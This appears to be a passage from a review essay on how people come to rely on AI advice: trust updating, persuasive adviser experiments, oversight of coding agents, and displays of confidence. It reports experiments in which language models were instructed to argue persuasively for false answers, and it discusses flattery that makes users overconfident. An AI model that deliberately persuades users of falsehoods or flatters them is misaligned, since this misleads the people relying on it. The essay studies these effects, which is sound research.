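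Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyse three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and others, people answered law school admission questions with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved their results, and the original researchers suspected that the explanations made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed it too often, but found that this barely worsened their results. Most of the shortfall came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Telling these participants to trust the system less would therefore have helped much less than showing them where it was likely to fail.

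In Lai and Tan's experiment, people judged hotel reviews with an AI system that was much better at the task than they were. Even a rational person would have gained almost nothing by considering people's judgments as well as the AI's, so Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together than either alone. Researchers could avoid this wasted effort by calculating the benchmark and the baseline from a small pilot before running a full study.

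Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, offers a simpler way to measure separately how well people tell right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice in general. Accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Each rate is converted to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. Sensitivity is the hit z-score minus the false-alarm z-score. The criterion is the average of the two z-scores with its sign reversed, so it is positive for people who tend to reject advice and negative for people who tend to accept it.

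On the 37 disagreements, E has a sensitivity of 0.53 and a criterion of −0.79, while F has a sensitivity of 1.68 and a criterion of 1.00. These figures include a small standard correction, because F's false alarm rate of zero has no finite z-score. F is better at telling right advice from wrong, and much more reluctant to accept advice at all. This method needs no estimate of what a rational person would know, but it doesn't show how reluctant F should have been. That depends on how often the assistant is right and how serious each kind of mistake is.

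### What the existing studies can show

Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, not just how much. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view, so even researchers who study appropriate reliance don't agree on what to measure.

Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and many of the tasks had little to do with what the participants knew. The results may not apply to a lawyer who has read hundreds of leases and has a client to answer to. Seven studies used simulated AI, with advice the researchers wrote or arranged themselves. This let them control when the advice was wrong, but invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than a real system's. The review also found that researchers pay less attention to under-reliance than to over-reliance.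 Thirteen studies reported a rate of over-reliance, and eight reported a rate of under-reliance.

In twenty studies, participants had to answer before they saw the advice. Outside the laboratory, people often see the advice first or at the same time as the problem. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may stick to an answer once they have given it, so this design may make them look less reliant than they normally are. It may also change how well they perform. Cabitza and Campagner compared ways of combining human judgment and AI advice in four medical tasks and found that none was best for all four.

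Researchers who don't ask for an initial answer can still compare how often people accept right and wrong advice. E accepts 78 of the 81 right answers and 15 of the 19 wrong ones, while F accepts 68 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Researchers can also compare people's accuracy with that of someone who accepts the same amount of advice at random. Schoeffer and colleagues did this for an experiment by Liu and others, in which participants accepted 86% of the advice of a system that was right 67% of the time. If they had accepted that much advice at random, they would have been right about 62% of the time. They were right 61.5% of the time, so they did no better than chance at choosing which advice to reject.

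### Assessing an assistant in use

A company can study its own records to find out whether its staff rely on an assistant appropriately. It can't learn this from experiments on other people with other systems. Suppose its staff use an assistant to draft replies to customers, and most enquiries are routine but some are unusual. If an error costs $100 and a perfect check costs $8, as before, checking saves money when the assistant's accuracy is below 92%.

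The company should sample each type of task separately, because a simple random sample would include few unusual enquiries. People who know the subject should then work out the right reply to each enquiry without seeing the assistant's draft or what the member of staff did with it, because they may defer to either. For some tasks, the company can find out whether a reply was right only later, for instance when a refund fails to arrive.

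The company also needs to know how much checking each draft received. Its software can record whether someone opened a source, how long they spent and what they changed. These signs are imperfect because an open page may go unread. The company should count reading the assistant's explanation separately from looking at the evidence behind it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the explanations more tended to report relying on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less.

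The results might look like this if staff sent every draft they didn't check and corrected every error they found:

| | Routine | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts sampled | 200 | 200 |
| Right | 190 (95%) | 120 (60%) |
| Sent without a check | 150 (75%) | 140 (70%) |
| Wrong drafts sent without a check | 7 | 52 |

Accuracy falls by 35 percentage points from routine to unusual enquiries, but the share of drafts that staff send unchecked falls by only 5 points. On routine enquiries, staff made 50 checks, which cost $400 and prevented three errors worth $300. On unusual ones, they skipped 140 checks that would have cost $1,120 and prevented errors worth $5,200. Staff needed to move their checks from routine enquiries to unusual ones. If the company had looked only at the total, which was about a quarter of all drafts checked, it might have told them to check more instead.

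Because the sample contains equal numbers of routine and unusual enquiries, the company has to weight the results by how common each type is. If nine enquiries in ten are routine, about 32 wrong routine drafts and 26 wrong unusual ones go out for every thousand enquiries.

These figures don't show why staff check so little on unusual enquiries. Staff may overestimate the assistant's accuracy, or they may know how accurate it is but lack the time to check. Asking them how many drafts in a hundred they expect to be right for each type of enquiry would help the company decide whether to give them better information or more time. To compare these results with how staff do alone, the company would have to withhold the assistant on some randomly chosen enquiries. Staff should know that the company is recording them, but knowing this may change their behaviour, as it did for the freelancers in Almog's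 experiment.

#### Planting errors

Even 200 routine drafts contain only ten errors, and staff sent seven of them uncorrected. The Wilson interval for their true rate of missing such errors runs from 40% to 89%, which is too wide to be useful. The company could collect more drafts, or it could plant errors itself. Planted errors don't need experts to find them, and the company could choose kinds that are rare but serious.

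But planted errors change what people should do. Replacing ten of the 190 correct drafts with wrong ones would lower the assistant's accuracy on routine enquiries from 95% to 90%. Checking is worthwhile below 92%, so staff who noticed the change would be right to check more, and the company would overestimate how careful they normally are. Planting one error in every 200 drafts would hardly affect accuracy, but the company would then need 2,000 drafts to plant ten errors.

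The planted errors should resemble real ones, so it makes sense to reuse the assistant's earlier mistakes. The company also has to keep any planted errors that staff miss from reaching customers. Planted errors test only whether people catch wrong drafts, so an employee who distrusted and rewrote every draft would get a perfect score.

#### Agents that take many steps

A user's reliance on an agent consists of decisions about when to look, what to approve and when to step in. Task success is a poor measure of how well users make these decisions. A user may approve a bad step that the agent later corrects, or inspect every step carefully and still see the task fail because of a website error at the end. Assessors should record each request for approval, what the user looked at before answering and how long the agent ran without anyone looking.

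The approvals then need to be weighted by how much a mistake would cost. If one user wrongly approves two file moves that cost $10 each to undo, and another wrongly approves one such move and a $1,000 deletion, both have made two errors, but the first has lost $20 and the second $1,010.

A user's approvals within one task are not independent. If the agent misunderstands the goal at the start, every later step may be wrong for the same reason, and a user who doesn't notice the misunderstanding will approve them all. Assessors should therefore sample whole tasks and count each task as one observation when they calculate margins of error.

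#### Outputs that are partly right

Raees and Papangelis note that most of these measures come from studies in which advice was either right or wrong and people either took it or didn't. A report or summary is usually right in some places and wrong in others, and people often keep most of it and change the rest.

When the user's answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance with the weight of advice, which is how far the user moves from their initial estimate towards the system's, divided by the difference between the two estimates. In the repair example, the user first estimated $500, the system estimated $400, and the best weight was 0.8. A user who settled on $460 would have a weight of 0.4, meaning they relied on the system half as much as they should have.

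For text, assessors can judge each statement in the output separately. Suppose a summary of a contract contains 20 statements, two of them wrong, and a lawyer changes five. If four of the changes only improve the style of correct statements and the fifth corrects an error, the lawyer has caught one of the two errors. Assessors should therefore count changes of meaning separately from changes of wording, because the total number of changes can make the checking look more careful than it was.

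A list of the summary's statements would still miss anything the assistant left out, such as a clause about early termination. To catch omissions, assessors need to list what the summary should contain before they read it. The omission is harder for the lawyer to catch, because she would have to read the contract to find out that the clause is missing from the summary.

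## How trust changes with repeated use

People can learn how good a system is by using it, but only from the results they see. For example, a lawyer who never finds out that a summary left out a clause has no reason to trust the next summary less. A simple statistical model shows how much the results people see should change their expectations.

### Learning from a track record

The model treats what a user expects at the start as if it were a record of past cases. If the user expects a success rate of p₀ and gives this the weight of S past cases, then after seeing c successes and f failures they should expect a rate of

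(S × p₀ + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

Statisticians can model a user's changing trust by updating a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. The mean of the curve is the success rate the user should expect. A user who expects a 90% success rate, and gives that expectation the weight of ten cases, has in effect seen nine successes and one failure. Five more failures make that nine successes in fifteen cases, so the user should now expect 60%.

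| Weight of the starting expectation of 90% | After five failures | After five successes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cases | 26% | 97% |
| 10 cases | 60% | 93% |
| 100 cases | 86% | 90% |

A researcher can estimate the weight by asking people how reliable they would expect the automation to be after a single failure. Someone who says their estimate would drop from 90% to 82% has a weight of about ten.

If the user doesn't notice the five failures and learns nothing from them, they will still expect 90%. If they mistake them for successes, they will expect 93%. More experience doesn't correct this. Suppose an assistant is right 60% of the time, and its user notices half of its errors and counts the rest as successes. The user's expectation will settle at 80%.

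The model also shows why failures can seem to count for more than successes. If the expectation of success starts at 90%, one success raises it by 0.9 percentage points and one failure lowers it by 8.2, although the formula gives both the same weight. At 50%, the two changes would be equal in size. So a sharp fall in trust after an error doesn't show that people overreact to errors, since anyone who expected success learns more from a failure.

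### Whether people learn this way

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) used a model of trust in which the automation's successes and failures can have different weights, and fitted it to data from 39 people. Participants steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, with help from a detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions were typically off by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for most people failures had more weight than successes.

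Unequal weights have a lasting effect. In this version of the model, trust in a system with reliability r eventually settles at

r × wₛ ÷ (r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f)

where wₛ and w_f are the weights of a success and a failure. With weights of 20 and 50, which Guo and Yang use as an illustration, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 78%. If this were an expected success rate, the person would underestimate the system forever. But Guo and Yang fitted the model to participants' ratings of their trust, not to their separate ratings of how reliable the drones seemed, so a rating of 78% need not be a mistake.

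How much one outcome changes a person's trust also depends on the system. *Learning to Trust* (2026) estimated this effect as a learning rate for people using AI systems that stated their confidence. When the AI was overconfident, errors changed people's baseline trust more than correct answers did (0.46 against 0.29). When it was underconfident, correct answers changed it more (0.51 against 0.14). People seem to have learned most from the outcomes that showed what was wrong with the AI's stated confidence. Designers therefore can't assume that one failure cancels a fixed number of successes.

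Many outcomes produce no visible change in trust. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate stayed exactly the same. On average, estimates moved about half as far as they should have under the beta model, but those that changed moved almost the full distance.

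Biswas and colleagues point out that people may round their answers, so the unchanged answers don't prove that they ignored two-thirds of what they saw. Under the model, someone who expects 90% should move up by less than one point after a success, and would report no change if they think in steps of five. Larger surprises made a change more likely, which fits rounding but would also fit people who pay attention only when something unexpected happens.

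Earlier research on automated cars found that trust can recover quickly. In simulator experiments published in 2019, drivers' trust rose during a faultless drive, fell when the car malfunctioned and pulled over, and returned to its previous level after the next overtaking manoeuvre. Under the beta model, it would take nine successes to bring trust back to 90% after one failure, but these drivers may not have counted a safe stop as a complete failure. Drivers who had learned beforehand why the car might malfunction, and had practised with a malfunction, showed no significant fall in trust. They had already allowed for the failure, so they learned little from it. The groups were small, and each driver experienced only one mild malfunction during the main drive.

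### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants in all these studies could see when the system failed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people have to judge this for themselves. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

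The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, whether true or false. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

The first experiment had 123 participants, who learned the right answer after each conversation, and the second had 128, who did not. In both, the fifth question was one participants were very unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 people to receive feedback or not, and to have a conversation or see only a one-line hint. This time the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong on it. The fourth experiment had 263 decision-makers,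 all of whom received feedback, and compared a model with human advisers.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Switched after adviser was always right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, model in conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, model in conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, model | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
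| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

With feedback, people followed the models with good records far more often. Without it, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. (The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is small enough to be chance.)

The 67% who followed the helpful model in the third experiment gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Their choice may have been reasonable, because judging by past answers, the model was more likely to be right than they were. It had just been right four times, including twice when they had been confident and wrong. Across the study, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

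A strong starting expectation could partly explain why 61% of users followed the never-right model in the first experiment. A user who began by expecting the model to be right 90% of the time, and gave that expectation the weight of ten cases, would still expect it to be right 64% of the time after four failures. That would be reason enough to follow it on a question where the user was almost guessing. The model's skill at arguing could explain the rest.

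Participants started with high trust. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the models persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with them. After four correct answers, they persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in language models through experience more than they gain it. The beta model similarly predicts that four successes would raise trust only from 90% to 93%.

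#### Noticing errors without trusting less

People without feedback still noticed errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the model disagreed with them, they followed the always-right model 83% of the time and the never-right one 53%. At the end, they said that the never-right model had made more mistakes. Yet in the fifth conversation they followed both models equally often.

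Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In the updating model, this would mean that people rejected the adviser's claim without counting it as a failure. A user who corrects an assistant's mistake and moves on may be doing the same thing.

Jones and colleagues found that true claims from models had only a limited persuasive advantage over false ones, which limits how well people can resist bad advice without a record of the model's accuracy. When they combined the experiments, true claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones among people who had been 90% sure of their original answer, but only about one point more persuasive among people who had been 50% sure. People usually ask an assistant about things they are unsure of, and this advantage is smallest in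 those cases.

The third experiment also tested one-line hints. With feedback, 25% of people followed a hint from an adviser that had always been right, and 6% followed one from an adviser that had always been wrong. The hints were less persuasive than conversation, but the adviser's record still affected whether people followed them. This suggests that people may simply learn whether an adviser's answers tend to be right, without forming a relationship with it. Flattery and wording can make a conversation more persuasive, whatever the adviser's record.

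#### Human advisers

Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with the models 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in the models, but persuasiveness accounts for at least part of it. The models' messages were about four times as long, and the human advisers had to defend assigned answers on subjects they often knew little about. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person. Most participants with a model worked it out, but those with a human adviser could only guess.

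A good record also helped the models much more than the human advisers. Jones and colleagues suggest this may be because the human advisers often explained even right answers badly. A doctor or an accountant who knew the subject might benefit more from a good record.

#### What short sessions leave open

Participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. Those in the fourth were adults in the United States who signed up online. No one earned more for being right, and Jones and colleagues excluded people who had looked things up, which real users can do. The researchers also measured beliefs immediately after each conversation, so the effects may not have lasted.

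The advisers also differed from ordinary assistants in having instructions to argue for the answers assigned to them, even false ones. An assistant that makes an honest mistake may expose it by hedging or contradicting itself. But an adviser that is always wrong is easier to detect than one that is occasionally wrong. An assistant that is right 80% of the time has a 41% chance of answering four questions in a row correctly, so even perfect feedback over four conversations would often reveal no errors. These experiments can't show what people learn over hundreds of conversations with such an assistant.

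### When an AI corrects a human adviser

People also see AI systems through the professionals who use them. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to plan a university timetable with a human adviser in a simulation. In some versions the adviser failed to notice that a course choice was invalid, and an AI assistant then caught the mistake, either at the adviser's request or while monitoring the session automatically. In other versions the adviser corrected the mistake without AI. Everyone received a valid timetable.

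The mistake lowered people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to consult the adviser again. Catching it did not raise their trust in the AI. Kim and colleagues infer that people hold the human adviser responsible even when an AI visibly shapes the result.

The beta model offers a simpler explanation. If a participant expected both the adviser and the AI to be right 90% of the time, then saw the adviser fail once and the AI succeed once, their expectation of the adviser should fall by about eight points and their expectation of the AI should rise by less than one. A study of this size would not detect such a small rise. Each participant had only one session, so the experiment can't show whether trust in the AI would grow after it had caught ten mistakes.

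### How users of coding agents change their checking

Records of real use cover much longer periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time of the study, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it approve its actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

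Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, and treating the rise as a simple loss of oversight would be a mistake.

But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people are supervising well. Only 32% of interruptions were made to supply missing context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start, since those who disliked the agent would have left, so the averages could change even if no individual's behavior did.

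#### Evidence of complacency

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. But they reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to read.

A 97% approval rate may be appropriate, because almost all of the requests may be safe. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused only 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

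It is hard to call this earned trust, since testers could see the danger in the request itself. But they were working in a test environment with nothing to lose, and might be more careful with their own files. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic was using the results to argue for replacing human approval with an automated check, so it would help to have someone else repeat the test.

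### Earned trust or complacency

Suppose a user checks all of an agent's actions in January but only one in five by June. With the $8 check and the $100 error from earlier, checking stops being worthwhile once the agent reaches 92% accuracy. If the agent has improved from 90% to 97% on this work, the user may be right to check less. If it is still at 90%, the user has become complacent, though the log of approvals would look the same in both cases.

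Checking less also changes what the user learns. If the agent stays 90% accurate and the user checks one action in five, counting the rest as successes, the user will notice errors in only 2% of actions and come to expect 98% accuracy. This seems to justify checking even less, so the user becomes complacent while apparently following the evidence.

The user can get a fair estimate of the agent's reliability by counting only the actions they checked, provided they chose those actions at random. Checking only actions that looked suspicious would make the agent seem worse than it is. If the user checked one action in five at random, it would take five times as many actions to collect the same amount of evidence as checking every action.

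To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and independently verify which of the agent's actions were right. They could then see whether each person checked less because errors became rarer, and whether checking fell less where errors do more harm. Anthropic's figures on approvals and interruptions don't link individual users' checking to the agent's errors. Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This fits earned trust, but Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and the figures are averages across staff.

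It would be most revealing to observe users when an agent gets worse, for example after an update that makes its old record a poor guide. If their trust depends on performance, it should fall and they should check more. But a slow response wouldn't prove that a user had stopped paying attention. In the beta model, someone who initially expected 90% accuracy, with that expectation given the weight of ten cases, and then saw 1,000 successes would still expect 98% accuracy after another 100 cases with 20 failures, even if they noticed every failure.

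That user mistakenly counts old cases as fully as new ones. If they reduced the weight of their past record by 2% with each new case, they would expect about 83% accuracy by the same point, close to the agent's new accuracy of 80%. Researchers could distinguish this user from an inattentive one by asking how many of the last 100 actions failed. This user would say about 20, while an inattentive user would say far fewer. This user needs to know that the agent has changed, but an inattentive user needs to start checking the agent's actions again.

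## What systems say and show to guide reliance

Users may not notice that an agent has got worse if it has a long good record, so they may need a warning. The model can express doubt in its answers, and the product around it can display a confidence score, disclose known limitations or ask users to think before they see an answer. All of these can change how much people rely on a system without making them better at choosing when to rely on it.

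### What a stated probability is worth

A stated probability helps a user decide what to check only if it is accurate, differs between answers and changes what the user does. Suppose, as before, that a perfect check costs $8 and an error costs $100, so an answer is worth checking if it has less than a 92% chance of being right. A user who knows only that the assistant gets 81 of the hundred questions right should check every answer. The table shows what happens if the assistant gives a probability with each answer and the user believes it.

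| Stated probability | Answers checked | Cost of checks | Cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 100 | $800 | $0 | $800 |
| 81% on all | All 100 | $800 | $0 | $800 |
| 95% on routine, 60% on unusual | 40 unusual | $320 | $300 | $620 |
| 95% on all | None | $0 | $1,900 | $1,900 |

Accurate confidence figures that differ between the two kinds of question save the user $180. A uniform figure of 81% is just as well calibrated but saves nothing. Overconfident figures are much worse than no figures, because they lead the user to skip worthwhile checks. A user who checks everything out of habit doesn't benefit from even the best figures.

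### Experiments with confidence scores

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act differently when a model's probabilities are more accurate. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers, with bonuses for approving loans that borrowers repaid and refusing those they didn't. Everyone saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Some participants saw probabilities that the researchers had corrected with a standard method, which cut the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain, and from 6 to less than 1 for loans.

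The correction made almost no difference to people's trust ratings, or to the correlation between the probabilities they saw and their decisions. The choice of measure may partly explain this. The method stretches and compresses probabilities but keeps them in the same order, and a correlation depends mostly on which cases get higher probabilities. People could have cancelled too many outings with the original forecasts and the right number with the corrected ones without changing the correlation much.

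The correlation did rise when the researchers also adjusted the figures for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological theory of risky choice, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. It describes the perceived probability as

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, an earlier estimate for people in the United States, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. So a system would have to display about 90% for people to act on a 79% chance.

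I would be wary of this as a general design, because the displayed figures are no longer true and would mislead anyone who took them literally or compared them with a record of outcomes. The experiments also measured how closely decisions followed the model, not how good the decisions were. Nizri and colleagues do cite earlier research by Vodrahalli and others in which people made more accurate decisions with a model that overstated its confidence. That can happen if people give good advice too little weight, but the same exaggeration would harm people who already follow advice too readily.

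Fregosi, Vicente Holgado and colleagues found a clearer benefit in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, in which 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI system. Well-calibrated confidence scores made their decisions 20% more accurate (95% interval 18% to 23%). The experiment could measure accuracy directly because logic puzzles have right answers, unlike the question of how likely one is to cancel an outing when the chance of rain is 40%.

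*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that miscalibrated confidence scores were hard for users to detect and made their reliance less appropriate. In a second experiment, participants got support for calibrating their trust. Their average trust in the system's accuracy was lower than in the first experiment when the system was overconfident (4.4 against 5.2) or underconfident (4.4 against 5.0), but hardly differed when it was well calibrated (5.0 against 5.2). Lower trust makes sense for the overconfident system, but an underconfident system is right more often than its scores suggest, so learning that its scores are off is a poor reason to trust its answers less.

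### Hedging, fluency and flattery

Chatbots can also express doubt in words. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research finding that answers beginning "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while impersonal statements of uncertainty worked less well. Perhaps readers thought the impersonal version described the subject rather than the answer. Either phrase would lose its value if the model attached it to every answer, for the same reason that a uniform 81% is useless.

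Features of an answer that aren't meant to signal confidence also affect trust. Liao, Lombrozo and Russakovsky asked people to think aloud while answering questions with a language model's help. Explanations, inconsistencies in those explanations, and sources all affected how much people relied on the model's answers. Inconsistencies are a useful clue because contradictory statements can't both be right. Sources also help, because they give readers something to check.

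Fluency is a much weaker clue. A model can write equally polished paragraphs about a real court case and an invented one, so a reader who treats polish as a sign of knowledge will trust both. Length and a human-like manner are weak clues too. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer responses made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Manzini and colleagues warn that a human-like manner can make up for low reliability in users' eyes.

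Besides having the persuasive power that Jones and colleagues mention, flattery can make users overconfident when they mistake it for independent agreement. Suppose a user is right 75% of the time on a set of yes-or-no questions, and an assistant that is right 60% of the time answers them independently. When the two agree, the user's answer is 82% likely to be right (0.45 ÷ 0.55). If the assistant simply endorses whatever the user suggests, the figure stays at 75%. A user who takes this flattery for independent agreement will be 7 percentage points too confident, and will also miss the disagreements that could have revealed their mistakes.

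### What developers ask of their models

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says people can sensibly depend on sources they can't check themselves, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and their trust responds to its reliability. This condition is close to the stricter standard that trustworthiness must cause trust. The constitution also asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and not to flatter people.

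OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives more detail about when to express doubt. Its 2025 versions advise a model to mention uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could do more harm. The model should normally express uncertainty in ordinary words and give percentages if asked. The document ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

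The advice to mention doubts that would change what the user does fits the reasoning about when to check an answer. With the costs above, a doubt that lowered the probability of a right answer from 99% to 96% wouldn't be worth mentioning, but one that lowered it from 96% to 80% would. But the model rarely has enough information to estimate the costs, since a question about a lethal dose of a drug, for example, might come from a novelist or a nurse.

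Both documents state aims, which is not evidence that a model achieves them. Even a model that followed these rules perfectly might not improve people's reliance, because readers may skip its hedges or interpret them differently than the developer intended. To find out, someone would have to compare how often people accept right and wrong answers with and without the recommended wording.

### Marking the uncertain parts of an answer

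A long answer may be sound in most places and doubtful in one, and a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer doesn't show where the doubt lies. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of detail in their experiment with medical questions. One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about its whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, with an uncertainty figure for each claim. A third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red, and could point at any word to see its figure. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information. Each group had 48 people, and each person answered eight questions.

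| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step of the reasoning | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shading individual words raised people's agreement with the model by about six points, whether its answers were right or wrong, so people were no better at choosing which answers to accept. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

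The diagram of the reasoning made people check less. They clicked on links in 32% of cases and searched the web in 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty information. They were about as accurate as that group, so the checks they skipped may not have helped much on questions this hard. One participant who reported carefully verifying answers and feeling very confident got only half of them right.

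These results don't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in where their uncertainty figures came from. The shading used the probability the model had assigned to each word, while the other two displays used the model's statements about its uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues did this deliberately, since each level of detail normally requires its own method. More accurate figures might have led to better decisions, but the researchers chose not to select answers that had them, because current models are often overconfident when wrong.

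The probability a model assigns to a word measures how predictable the word is, which is only loosely connected with whether the sentence is true. A model might split the probability between "car" and "vehicle" in a true sentence, yet assign a high probability to a false date. A reader who doesn't know this could worry about the wrong words.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, also tested shaded words, as one of three ways to modify a language model's advice. Each of their 400 participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and twice estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a bonus for accuracy. Good and bad advice appeared equally often. On the law school questions, participants were right 36% of the time alone and 46% with advice.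 They would have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or GPT-4o had given it.

In the version with shading, words were pink if the model had given them a probability below about 61% and red if below about 37%. On the law school questions, the shading made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice than a control group that saw plain advice. They also thought less of the advice and seemed to follow right advice less often, though the difference in following right advice could be due to chance.

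So shading words raised acceptance in one experiment and lowered it in the other. One possible reason is that Bo and colleagues' participants had already given their own answer and could return to it when the red words made them wary. People facing a hard medical question with no answer of their own may have taken the shading as a sign that the model had been careful.

### Ranges for uncertain forecasts

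When an answer is a number, a system can show a range. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers who carry passengers or deliver food through apps such as Uber a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The drivers used it repeatedly, so they could compare its estimates with their real earnings. The basic version showed average earnings for the week and for each hour. The second replaced the weekly total with daily totals. The third added a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. The fourth showed the same ranges but described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, while the other versions said "you will earn".

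The researchers expected ranges to lower trust by making the tool's errors more visible, but ranges raised trust. If a driver earns $500 in a week, a prediction of $600 looks wrong by $100, while a range of $450 to $750 looks right. The extra trust is reasonable if the range is accurate. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain the driver's earnings in about eight weeks out of ten, so a driver whose earnings fell below it in five weeks out of ten would have good reason to trust the tool less.

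More worryingly, the daily figures and the hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust in it was low. If a driver's trust was low because the estimates had been wrong, a change of wording was no reason to rely on them more. Chen and colleagues measured trust and willingness to rely, so we don't know whether any of the designs helped drivers choose better working hours. They concluded from interviews that such tools need to set expectations for individual drivers, whose experiences varied a lot. An accurate average for all drivers could still be a poor guide for someone who works in a quiet suburb.

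### Disclosing limitations

Developers can also describe a system's weaknesses before people start using it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* randomly assigned its 418 participants to five introductions to the skin cancer system. One group saw no example predictions, a second saw two confident ones, a third saw two doubtful ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening the same photograph could change the prediction a lot.

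People who learned about this weakness trusted the system's predictions more than people who saw no examples, by 73 to 67 on a scale from 0 to 100. They also estimated its accuracy about six points higher. People who saw the same examples but weren't told about the weakness averaged 71, which wasn't significantly different from 73. The extra trust may therefore have come mostly from the examples or from a longer introduction, rather than from candour about the weakness.

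It is also unclear whether the higher trust was better calibrated. The group shown the weakness and the group shown no examples differed significantly in calibration on only three of the study's six measures of performance. Participants also had little opportunity to apply what they had learned. A warning about blurred photographs helps someone who can notice the blur and retake the photograph, but these participants could only rate the predictions they were given.

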